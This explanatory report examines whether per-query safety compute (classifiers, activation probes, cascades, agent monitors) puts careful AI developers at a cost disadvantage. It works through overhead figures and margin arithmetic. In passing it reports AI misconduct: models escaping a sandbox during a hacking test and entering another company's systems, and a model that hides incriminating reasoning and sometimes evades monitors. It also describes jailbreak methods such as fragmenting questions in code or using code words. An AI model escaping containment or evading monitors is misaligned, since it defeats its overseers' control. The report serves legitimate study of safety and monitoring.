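# Do recurring safety compute costs put careful AI developers at a competitive disadvantage?

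## What is a recurring safety cost, and why might it put a careful developer behind?

A recurring safety cost is money an AI developer spends to prevent harm each time its model answers someone. The usual example is a classifier, a second, smaller model that reads the request or the answer and labels it acceptable or harmful. The classifier runs on chips the developer must buy or rent, so a developer that uses one spends more per answer than a rival that doesn't, and must charge more or accept a lower profit. It is hard to know how much this hurts the developer, or for how long, because almost nobody has measured it in AI. The closest evidence is on the cost of controlling pollution, which economists have studied since the 1970s.

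### What an answer costs

Training a leading AI model takes weeks or months. Running the trained model to produce an answer is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word, and developers that sell access to businesses usually charge by the token. Longer answers therefore cost more, as does longer reasoning before an answer.

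Training is a fixed cost, the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Inference is a marginal cost, the cost of serving one more query. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives rough costs for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, of about $40 million for training and a few cents per query. Unlike ordinary software, which has almost no marginal cost, AI costs money each time it is used. Cheaper tokens may not remove this cost, because developers use the savings to let models reason for longer, as *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on AI and the structure of companies, describes.

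Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A developer that takes in $10 for a batch of answers and spends $4 producing them has a gross margin of 60 percent. It must pay for research, salaries and the next training run out of the remaining $6.

Safety overhead is the compute used by safety measures divided by the compute used by the model they protect. A classifier that uses 5 units of compute for every 100 that the main model uses has an overhead of 5 percent. Published figures do not always use that denominator. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that the classifiers of his company, Anthropic, account for close to 5 percent of total inference costs in some models. If that total includes the classifiers, the overhead is 5/95, or about 5.3 percent. The two percentages differ little at this size but greatly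 for heavier safeguards. A safeguard that takes half of the total has an overhead of 100 percent.

### Three costs of care

Developers pay for safety in three ways, and each behaves differently as the business grows.

- Compute on every query. This covers classifiers, monitors that read what an AI agent is doing, and the practice of drafting several answers and keeping the safest. Twice as many queries mean roughly twice the bill.
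- One-off work before release, such as building the classifier, paying people to rate answers, or hiring testers to attack the model. The developer pays once per model, and every further customer makes the cost per query smaller.
- Delay. A model that waits for more tests earns nothing in the meantime, and a rival may release first. Anthropic put off training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

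Whether recurring costs put a careful developer behind depends on how much compute safety measures use on every query. The other two costs matter here mainly because developers can trade one cost for another. Engineers who spend longer on a classifier can often reduce the compute it uses per query, which replaces a marginal cost with a fixed one.

Safety researchers were calling the extra cost of making a system safe the "alignment tax" well before anyone ran classifiers at scale. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the phrase to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with popularising it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax into performance taxes (the safer model does worse at something), development taxes (staff, compute and human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes. He guessed that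 developing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The alignment steps had taken about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time he wrote, his team could do them in three.

Leike's most useful step was to express lost performance as extra inference compute. If the safer model needs T percent more compute to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T percent. Running the model twice on every task and keeping the better answer is a 100 percent tax. Leike counts running it four times on a tenth of tasks as a 40 percent tax, but the figure is 30 percent if the developer would have done one of those four runs anyway.

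Leike's definition also includes losses in product quality. A safety measure that blocks harmless requests (false positives) makes the product worse even if it costs nothing to run. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose cautious filters interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were adopted more widely, though he noted that the products differed in other ways.

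### Who thinks care is a handicap

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) considers several companies building similar systems. If one cuts its spending on safety, security and impact evaluation to move faster, the others can expect to place lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut too. The cuts can continue until winning is barely worth it.

Bengio's 2025 report added a reason to expect this in AI in particular. The leader can take most of the market when fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and each user attracts more users, so developers are tempted to cut any corner that would give them a lead. The supporting evidence came from outside AI. For instance, early commercial airlines with thin margins sometimes skimped on safety procedures to keep fares competitive. Bengio conceded that direct studies of safety investment in AI were "currently lacking".

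A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second edition that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that prioritize speed. Their example was a developer that delays a release for more testing and loses market share to a less cautious rival. They extended the argument to countries, which may hesitate to slow their own developers if others do not. They did not estimate the size of the loss. They also observed that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which would be surprising if the disadvantage were overwhelming.

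Nearly all of this argument is about speed. A developer that skips a month of tests ships a month sooner, regardless of what each query costs. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) is also about speed rather than query costs, and reports industry insiders' doubts that the race for AI supremacy is compatible with safety at all.

Far fewer people have made the argument about cost per query, but Leike and Amodei both have. Leike thought even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, since businesses that reach a model through an API (a connection from their own software) can switch suppliers easily. Amodei wrote that classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins, that some other companies also run them, and that any company could lower its costs by removing them. He knows these costs first-hand, but he also runs a company that already pays them and would like its rivals to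 have to pay them too. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share offering that safety measures may slow it relative to competitors and affect revenue growth. That is weak evidence, since lawyers fill the risk pages of a prospectus with everything that might go wrong.

There are also theoretical reasons for doubt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on game-theoretic models and behavioural experiments, and concludes that competition can reduce safety under some conditions, but not always. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on someone else's AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe. These businesses will pay the provider more for a safer model, and competition among them generally raises safety investment. However, the paper assumes the businesses are all alike, whereas real customers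 differ.

### Why pollution control is the nearest case

A coal-fired power station can use a scrubber to wash sulphur dioxide out of its exhaust. The scrubber costs money to build and then consumes limestone and electricity for as long as the station runs. It gives people downwind cleaner air but doesn't improve the electricity that customers buy. Economists call the pollution an externality because it harms people outside the sale, and they call the firm's spending to reduce it abatement cost.

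A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons runs on every request, including those from people who want a spreadsheet fixed and gain nothing they would notice. It benefits the possible victims of an attack. Amodei called the temptation to drop such classifiers a "classic negative externalities problem", and Bengio likened many potential harms from AI to pollution and tobacco. Neither took the comparison much further. The comparison is still useful because economists have decades of data on how environmental rules affect firms that bear a recurring cost mostly for other people's benefit.

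Some safety measures also benefit the developer that pays for them. *The Headless Firm* points out that when an AI agent signs contracts or settles payments, the expected cost of a mistake is far larger than the cost of the compute. Buyers want checks that catch such mistakes, and may well pay for them. A developer that releases a dangerous model can also lose its users' trust, which gives it another reason to invest in safety. The pollution comparison therefore fits measures against misuse better than measures that make a model more reliable.

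The law is one of two differences that affect how far the pollution evidence applies to AI. Governments compelled most of the abatement spending that economists have studied, whereas most AI risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues surveyed it in early 2026. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but Amodei wrote in January that nothing obliged a company to keep its classifiers. Some firms have legal room to spend money for the benefit of outsiders, though this does not oblige them to run any particular safeguard. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, describes the company on its cover as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects.

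An AI developer can often switch off a safety classifier, whereas a steel mill under a clean-air law cannot switch off its filters when orders fall. If safety costs became a burden, the first sign might therefore be a weaker safeguard, with the developer's market share unchanged. For the same reason, the safety costs we can observe in AI are ones that some developer has already decided it could afford, so they probably understate what stricter care would cost.

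The other difference is that AI business would probably shift faster than heavy industry did in response to a cost gap of the same size. Moving a factory takes years and means abandoning the old buildings. A business that buys AI through an API can switch to another developer with little effort, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and run it with or without safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count regulatory arbitrage, where firms relocate to escape stricter rules, among the problems of governing AI across borders. Existing data centres stay where they are, but a developer can build or rent its next one abroad. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies taxes tied to a place, such as those on domestic AI infrastructure, as a particular risk to national competitiveness.

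### Costs that one firm bears and costs that all bear

If five developers sell similar models and all run the same classifiers, the expense is a common cost. Each pays more per query, so prices rise a little or profits shrink a little, but none falls behind the others. If only one of the five runs the classifiers, its cost is unilateral, and all of it becomes a cost gap, the difference in cost per query between the careful developer and its rivals. The careful developer pays the same amount for the classifiers in both cases, so its competitive position depends less on that amount than on how far it exceeds what rivals spend.

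This is why Amodei worries about a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. If one developer removes its classifiers, it can undercut the rest, which gives them a reason to do the same. Once they all have, none has an advantage and the protection is gone.

Strictly, this is a prisoner's dilemma only if the developers end up worse off when they all drop their classifiers. They would if an attack led to lawsuits and harsh laws against the whole industry, or if their leaders care about preventing one for its own sake. Each company then wants the others to keep their classifiers, and an industry standard with outside checks could hold. If the damage falls entirely on outsiders, every developer is better off without the classifiers and has no reason to agree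 to a standard. Only the law, or customers who insist on classifiers, could then make all developers bear the cost. Amodei seems to allow for both possibilities, since he favours voluntary standards and third-party evaluation but expects that government action may be necessary in the end.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that sets its safeguards. The policy now separates measures the company plans to take whatever others do from measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic had managed its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons alone and "at reasonable costs", but warned that this might not hold for stricter ones. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer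 reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's prospectus as making the same distinction, in that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic has therefore been willing to bear a few percent of inference cost alone, but not an open-ended pause.

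A developer can share a safety cost with some rivals but not others. If a law required every large American developer to run classifiers, none would fall behind the others as a result, but all would be at a cost disadvantage to developers the law did not cover. Mills noted that the leading labs already have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. Amodei suggested in a footnote that companies might share their advances in making classifiers efficient, which would narrow the gap by lowering careful developers' costs, without forcing less careful developers to adopt classifiers.

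## How much compute do AI safety measures use, and is the share falling?

Classifiers now need far less compute. A system that Anthropic published in February 2025 to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons added 23.7 percent to the compute of the model it protected. Its successor, in January 2026, added about 1 percent and seems to have been at least as hard to get past. But developers now also check much more than requests about weapons, including what AI agents do when they can run code or use other software. In August 2026 OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring agents at roughly 20 percent.

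### Two extra models on every conversation

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that leaves the main model unchanged and adds two smaller models, called classifiers. The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's model Claude then writes many requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Engineers train the classifiers on these examples. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway.

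Anthropic tested the system with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86 percent worked on an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4 percent worked with the system in place. The system increased compute by 23.7 percent. In a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals, which was not statistically significant.

The 23.7 percent figure is for a version already revised to use less compute. An earlier prototype held out against 183 people who spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical. The revised version's figure is still more than twice the 10 percent that Leike thought in 2022 might be prohibitive.

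### Reusing the main model's computation

When a model processes a request, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which encode some of the text's meaning. A separate classifier doesn't use these activations, so it has to process the same text from scratch. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model at the time, adds about 25 percent to inference costs.

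Researchers have tried two shortcuts for detecting harmful text, both of which reuse activations that the main model has already computed. The first is a probe, about the simplest kind of detector, which multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the text is. The second is a copy of the main model's last layer, retrained to take the activations and label the text as harmful or not.

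The team trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to learn how to make biological weapons, and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes. The retrained layer used roughly 4 percent of the main model's compute and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used 25 percent. The probe that used the least compute, roughly 0.1 percent, performed between separate classifiers that used 2 and 9 percent. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because one dangerous sentence in a long prompt barely moves the average. The better probe scored each token and kept a running average, so a short burst of harmful text stood out.

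Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret, so the 4 and 0.1 percent are illustrations, but the order of magnitude is easy to check on a public model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe on all the model's layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

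*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Probes on the model recognised high-stakes conversations about as well as separate monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Compute per token is roughly proportional to parameter count, so a separate monitor of that size would have added about 11 to 17 percent to the model's compute.

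The main weakness of the Anthropic study is that nobody attacked the probes themselves. Some of its harmful test prompts came from human attackers, but those attackers had been trying to beat other defences on other versions of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model the attacker is manipulating.

### The cascade formula

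Most requests have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to run a good classifier on all of them. In a cascade, a cheap check runs on everything and escalates only what looks suspicious to a costly check. The overhead is then

overhead = cost of the cheap check + (share escalated × cost of the costly check)

where both costs are percentages of the main model's compute. Suppose a probe costs 0.1 percent and escalates 5 percent of traffic to a classifier that costs 20 percent. The overhead is 0.1% + 5% × 20% = 1.1%. If the classifier ran on everything, it would be 20 percent.

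Nearly all of that 1.1 percent comes from the escalated traffic. Doubling the probe's compute would raise the total only to 1.2 percent, while doubling the share of traffic it escalates would raise the total to 2.1 percent. The developer therefore controls the total mainly by setting the score at which the probe escalates traffic. The total also depends on the customers. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, so a developer that sells mostly to biologists would probably use more compute on safety than one that sells mostly to accountants.

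In a cascade, a check that uses little compute screens requests and escalates suspicious ones to a check that uses more. The first check can raise many false alarms, because an escalated request gets a second look instead of a refusal. But it must not miss attacks, since requests it passes as harmless never reach the second check. In their study of low-compute monitors, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade to cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy, but they tested it only on a fixed set of prompts. An attacker who could keep trying might find attacks that the first check misses.

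### From 24 percent to about 1

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested a cascade against attackers who could keep trying. The work began with two kinds of attack that the old system missed. In one, attackers scattered a harmful question through computer code as harmless-looking fragments and had the model reassemble it. In the other, they got the model to use code words, so that chemical reagents appeared in the answer as "food flavorings". The old system had checked requests and answers separately, and defending against these attacks took more compute.

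Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each request and its answer together. The rate of serious breaches fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. The exchange classifier used 50 percent more compute than the pair.

They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which used a third as much compute and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Most of that saving came from ordinary engineering, as a newer classifier model and better software gave a threefold reduction on their own. By the formula, the small classifier now accounted for 77 percent of the total compute, because it used 33 units on every request while the full classifier used an average of 10.

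The final version instead uses a probe for the low-compute first check. The probe runs on every exchange and escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, which works better than either alone because probes and classifiers tend to make different mistakes. The exchange classifier uses 150 percent of the old system's compute, the first cascade 27.8 percent and the final system 3.5 percent.

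The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, an intermediate design. The saving relative to the old system is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the final overhead at roughly 1 percent of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is close to the 0.8 percent obtained by taking 3.5 percent of the old system's 23.7 percent overhead. It also fits the cascade formula if the Haiku classifier uses about 18 percent as much compute as Opus, because 5.5 percent of 18 percent is 1 percent.

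The trial on real traffic, however, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to a smaller line of models than Opus. The same classifier would be a larger share of a smaller model's compute. If Sonnet used a third as much compute per answer as Opus, for instance, the overhead would be nearer 3 percent. This may partly explain why Amodei gave a figure that month of close to 5 percent for some models. His figure may also have included older classifiers or classifiers for other kinds of harm.

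In that month-long trial, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop, relative to the 0.38 percentage points measured for the first system in 2025. In the paper's table, however, the first system refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, which would make the drop about a third. Either way, very few customers would notice, which matters because blocking a harmless request can mean lost business.

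A defence that uses less compute is not a real saving if it is easier to break. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, finding one serious breach and no universal jailbreak. At the old system's rate, they would have found about four breaches. One breach is too few to show that the final system is better, but there is no sign that it is worse. Such tests are limited evidence, though, because experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

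Other developers can get similar savings. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, Google DeepMind arrived at the same basic design, in which a probe runs first and a language model reviews whatever the probe escalates. It applied the design to hacking, which is harder to detect because so much legitimate security work resembles an attack. Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against every method it tried. Costs can fall outside software too, as they did for power station scrubbers when engineers gained experience with them.

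Anthropic has since reused computation to look for a much wider range of harms. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation straight after responding. They added a short instruction for Claude to report whether the conversation involved anything potentially harmful, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. The system has already stored its processing of the conversation in memory (the "KV cache"), so it only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens.

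On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless ones. That error rate is 20 times the refusal rate in the Sonnet trial and would be far too high for blocking answers automatically, but it is more tolerable for choosing conversations to review. Anthropic has used self-assessment as an additional layer since June 2026 and has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Because self-assessment runs alongside the classifiers instead of replacing them, it adds a small amount of compute to what they already use.

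### OpenAI's 16 and 20 percent

OpenAI's published figures are much higher. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool that reasons step by step about whether a piece of content breaks a written policy. An ordinary classifier learns the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so engineers must retrain it when the policy changes. With Safety Reasoner, they only need to edit the policy's text. But Safety Reasoner generates tokens as it reasons, so each judgment is slow and uses a lot of compute.

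OpenAI limits the compute that Safety Reasoner uses by first running small, fast classifiers to pick out content about topics such as biology or self-harm. Safety Reasoner then reviews only that content. For images and for the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks the output repeatedly during generation. In some launches in 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of total compute. OpenAI often uses the most compute for safety reasoning at launch, when it applies strict policies because it knows least about how people will use the new model. It adjusts the policies as it learns more.

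The 20 percent figure comes from a different kind of monitoring, which checks for what a model might do on its own initiative. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the incident and the slowdown that followed. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

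OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, put monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". It required monitoring for:

- all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor;
- all other inference in which Astra uses tools.

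The list of inference workloads includes training because a model in reinforcement learning produces huge numbers of attempts, and each attempt is inference. OpenAI said the monitoring overhead varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads. Astra was still unreleased, so none of its use was ordinary customer traffic. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said that the overhead reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitored, so outsiders could not tell whether the 20 percent applied to most of its compute or a small part.

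Sixteen days later, on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release of Astra said that the company had added the monitoring to all tool-using inference in the external deployment, "with significant compute cost". The overview gives no percentage, but it describes the system as parallel to the internal one. From then on, OpenAI had to pay for monitoring each time a customer's agent used a tool, so the cost grew with sales.

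Compute use as high as 20 percent is surprising for this monitoring, because it already uses the method that kept compute use low for Anthropic's classifiers. Detectors that inspect the model's activations run on every token, and only suspicious activity goes on to further checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, human review. The same formula applies, with an added term for each layer.

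If the probes add 0.1 percent to compute and escalate 10 percent of activity, the later layers must use about twice as much compute as the activity they examine to bring the total to 20 percent. If the probes escalate 5.5 percent, as Anthropic's did, the later layers must use about 3.6 times as much. OpenAI has not published these shares, but ratios of that size are believable because its investigators do more than a weapons classifier, which judges one exchange and produces a score. They review tool actions, written reasoning and the full sequence of events for data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. An agent's steps can each be harmless alone but harmful together, and a brief check of each step would miss that.

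### Why the percentages do not line up

As the table shows, these numbers measure different things, so they are not evidence of a fall from 24 percent to 1 percent at Anthropic or a rise from 16 percent to 20 percent at OpenAI.

| Source | Safety measure | Published figure | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Weapons classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.7% | Compute of the unguarded model |
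| OpenAI, October 2025 | Safety reasoning in some launches | Up to 16% | "Total compute" |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Weapons classifiers, if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 | About 1% | Compute added to the model's traffic |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Classifiers in some Claude models | Close to 5% | Total inference costs |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitoring of tool use, mostly in research | Roughly 20% | Inference compute being monitored |

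OpenAI's 16 percent is a share of "total compute", while its later 20 percent is measured against the compute used to run the model. If "total compute" means serving the model plus checking it, then 16 units of every 100 went on safety and 84 on the model. That is an overhead of 16/84, or 19 percent, almost the same as the later figure. If the total included training or anything else, the overhead on the model's answers was higher, but it can't be calculated from what OpenAI published.

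The share of traffic a safety measure covers matters at least as much as its overhead on that traffic. A 20 percent overhead on a tenth of a developer's inference raises its whole inference bill by 2 percent. Anthropic's probe adds 1 percent, but it runs on all of the model's traffic. A developer that reports a 20 percent overhead could therefore spend little more than one that reports 1 percent.

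The same safeguard also has a lower overhead on a larger main model. A classifier that uses 2 units of compute adds 20 percent to a model that uses 10 units, but 5 percent to one that uses 40. A developer that moves its customers to a larger model will therefore report a lower overhead, even if its safeguards are no more efficient. Running a Haiku-sized classifier on every exchange of a Haiku-sized model would roughly double the compute, which makes a probe close to essential for small models. The compute used for self-assessment rises and falls with the main model's, because the main model does the assessing.

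A fair comparison would vary only the safeguard and keep the model, mix of traffic and standard of protection the same. The comparison of four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes closest, because all four are designed to stop the same kind of attack and the paper reports their compute on a single scale. But the guarded model was sometimes Sonnet and sometimes Opus, and the testers' questions changed partway through.

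### The monitorability tax

Overhead figures leave out some of the compute used for safety because it is part of the main model's own compute. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of it currently depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. A monitor can search that reasoning for signs of a plan to cheat or steal data, but only if the model writes down the relevant part.

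*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, compares a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller model that reaches the same level of ability by reasoning at greater length. The smaller model was easier to monitor because it wrote out more of its reasoning, but it used more inference compute in total. OpenAI called this extra compute a "monitorability tax". A developer can avoid it by choosing the larger model, but that model's reasoning is harder to follow.

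Classifier figures miss the extra compute used when a developer chooses a different model for safety reasons, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a large model uses 100 units of compute on a task and its monitor uses 5. For safety, the developer switches to a smaller model that reasons for longer and uses 130 units, and the monitor, with more to read, uses 6.5. The monitor uses 5 percent as much compute as the model in both cases, but the total has risen by 30 percent, from 105 units to 136.5.

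It is not clear that any developer uses extra compute on a large scale to keep its models monitorable. OpenAI's recent releases suggest that it has accepted some loss of monitorability instead. According to OpenAI's overview, Astra is less monitorable than Sol, has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol in its ordinary tests, so the lower monitorability is not direct evidence of worse behaviour.

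Keeping the same level of oversight is likely to take more compute in future. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs, which are how much a model can work out without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes increase the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. The paper calls both signs imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The AI Security Institute also warns that some of the most useful oversight techniques could degrade. To compensate, a developer would have to give up more efficiency in its main model or put more resources into other checks, such as reading activations and investigating actions.

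### Cheaper checks, and more to check

The compute overhead of a fixed safety task has clearly fallen. Blocking universal jailbreaks about weapons took nearly 24 percent extra compute in early 2025 and about 1 percent a year later. Part of the drop is because the newer figure is for a larger model, but model size alone can't explain the 29-fold reduction in the paper's table. The savings came mostly from work the developer does once, such as training the probe, tuning the cascade and paying people to attack it.

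Safety measures have also taken on more tasks. In 2025 Anthropic's classifiers covered a few kinds of weapon. By late 2026 its self-assessment covered potential misuse in general, Google DeepMind had built probes for hacking, and OpenAI was monitoring its own models for unauthorised behaviour, first in research and then when customers used them. Each added measure uses compute, and the total overhead is the sum of each measure's overhead multiplied by the share of inference it covers.

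Agents therefore have a large effect on total overhead. For example, a developer might run weapons classifiers on all its inference, which adds 1 percent to compute, and monitor tool use, which adds 20 percent to the inference that involves tools. If a tenth of its inference involves tools, its overall overhead is 3 percent. If half does, it is 11 percent, and if nearly all does, it approaches 21 percent. The developer's overhead would rise as customers moved from asking questions to delegating work, even if its safeguards stayed the same or used somewhat less compute.

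OpenAI's 20 percent figure may well fall too. The company expanded the system in a hurry after a serious incident, called the figure a current estimate, and tends to commit heavy resources at first and adjust later. Newer models and better software alone gave Anthropic a threefold saving, and a similar saving would bring OpenAI's figure to about 7 percent. A fall to 1 percent looks much less likely. OpenAI already runs probes first, so it can't make that saving again. Most of the remaining compute goes to examining long sequences of actions closely enough to understand them, which gets harder as models' written reasoning becomes less informative.

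## What does a higher cost per query do to profit, price and market share?

The effect depends mostly on gross margin. A developer that spends 30 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers can increase that spending by a fifth and still keep most of its profit. A developer that spends 85 cents would lose money, because the increase would be 17 cents and it had only 15 cents left. The loss is larger for high-margin developers when compute is scarce, and much smaller when rivals bear the same cost.

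### Profit at the same price

Let m be the gross margin and h the safety overhead. For each dollar of revenue, a developer spends 1 − m dollars on serving its customers and keeps m dollars as profit. The overhead adds h(1 − m) dollars to the spending. If the developer keeps its price and sells as much as before, then

share of profit lost = h(1 − m) / m

A hypothetical developer of a leading model charges $10 for a batch of queries that costs $3 to serve, a 70 percent margin. If safety compute raises the serving cost by 20 percent, or 60 cents, profit falls from $7 to $6.40, a loss of 8.6 percent. If it raises the cost by 1 percent, or 3 cents, profit falls by 0.4 percent.

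The other firm is a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own or rented chips and sells access to them. It charges $1 for a batch that costs 85 cents to serve. A 20 percent overhead adds 17 cents, or 113 percent of its 15-cent profit, so it loses 2 cents on every batch. A 1 percent overhead takes 5.7 percent of its profit. The host breaks even at an overhead of about 18 percent, while the developer could run safeguards that used twice as much compute as the model and still make a gross profit.

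Profit here means gross profit. If the developer spends $6 of its $7 gross profit on research, salaries and training, the extra 60 cents for safety compute equals 60 percent of the remaining $1. The formula also assumes that the whole cost of serving is compute. If 50 cents of the $3 serving cost went to card fees and customer support, a 20 percent compute overhead would add 50 cents instead of 60.

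### Raising the price instead

Either firm could respond by charging more. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that ends up in the price. If a firm's cost rises by 60 cents and it raises its price by 30 cents, its pass-through is 50 percent. How much a firm can pass on depends on how many customers would leave. Economists measure this by own-price elasticity, the percentage of sales a firm loses when it alone raises its price by one percent.

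Elasticity is hard to observe, but a firm's margin gives a clue to it. Suppose a firm raises its price by 1 percent. It gains 1 percent on the sales it keeps. If its elasticity is e, it also loses e percent of its sales, and on each one it gives up the margin m, so the loss is e × m percent of revenue. If the gain is larger than the loss, the firm should raise its price further, and if it is smaller, the firm should cut its price. At the most profitable price the two are equal, so e × m = 1, or

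m = 1 / e

By this rule, elasticity is about 1.4 for the developer with a 70 percent margin and about 6.7 for the host with a 15 percent margin. If the developer's customers were as ready to leave as the host's, the developer could not keep its 70 percent margin.

If the developer passes on the whole 60 cents, its price rises by 6 percent and it loses about 8.6 percent of its sales. This is the same as the percentage of profit it would lose by absorbing the cost, because the cost increase is h(1 − m) as a share of the price, and multiplying that by an elasticity of 1/m gives the profit formula again. For a small cost, the formula therefore gives both the share of profit a firm loses if it absorbs the cost and roughly the share of sales it loses if it passes on all of it.

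The best response is usually to pass on part of the added cost. If each extra cent on the price drives away the same number of customers (a straight-line demand curve), a firm whose rivals keep their prices fixed does best to pass on half. The developer then charges $10.30, loses 4.3 percent of its sales and makes 8.4 percent less profit, which is only slightly less than the 8.6 percent it would lose by leaving its price unchanged.

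Repricing matters more to the host. It can't absorb 17 cents without selling at a loss, and it would lose practically all its customers if it passed on the full amount. If it passes on half, its price rises to $1.085, and it loses 57 percent of its sales and 81 percent of its profit. With a 1 percent overhead, the host loses about 3 percent of its sales and 6 percent of its profit.

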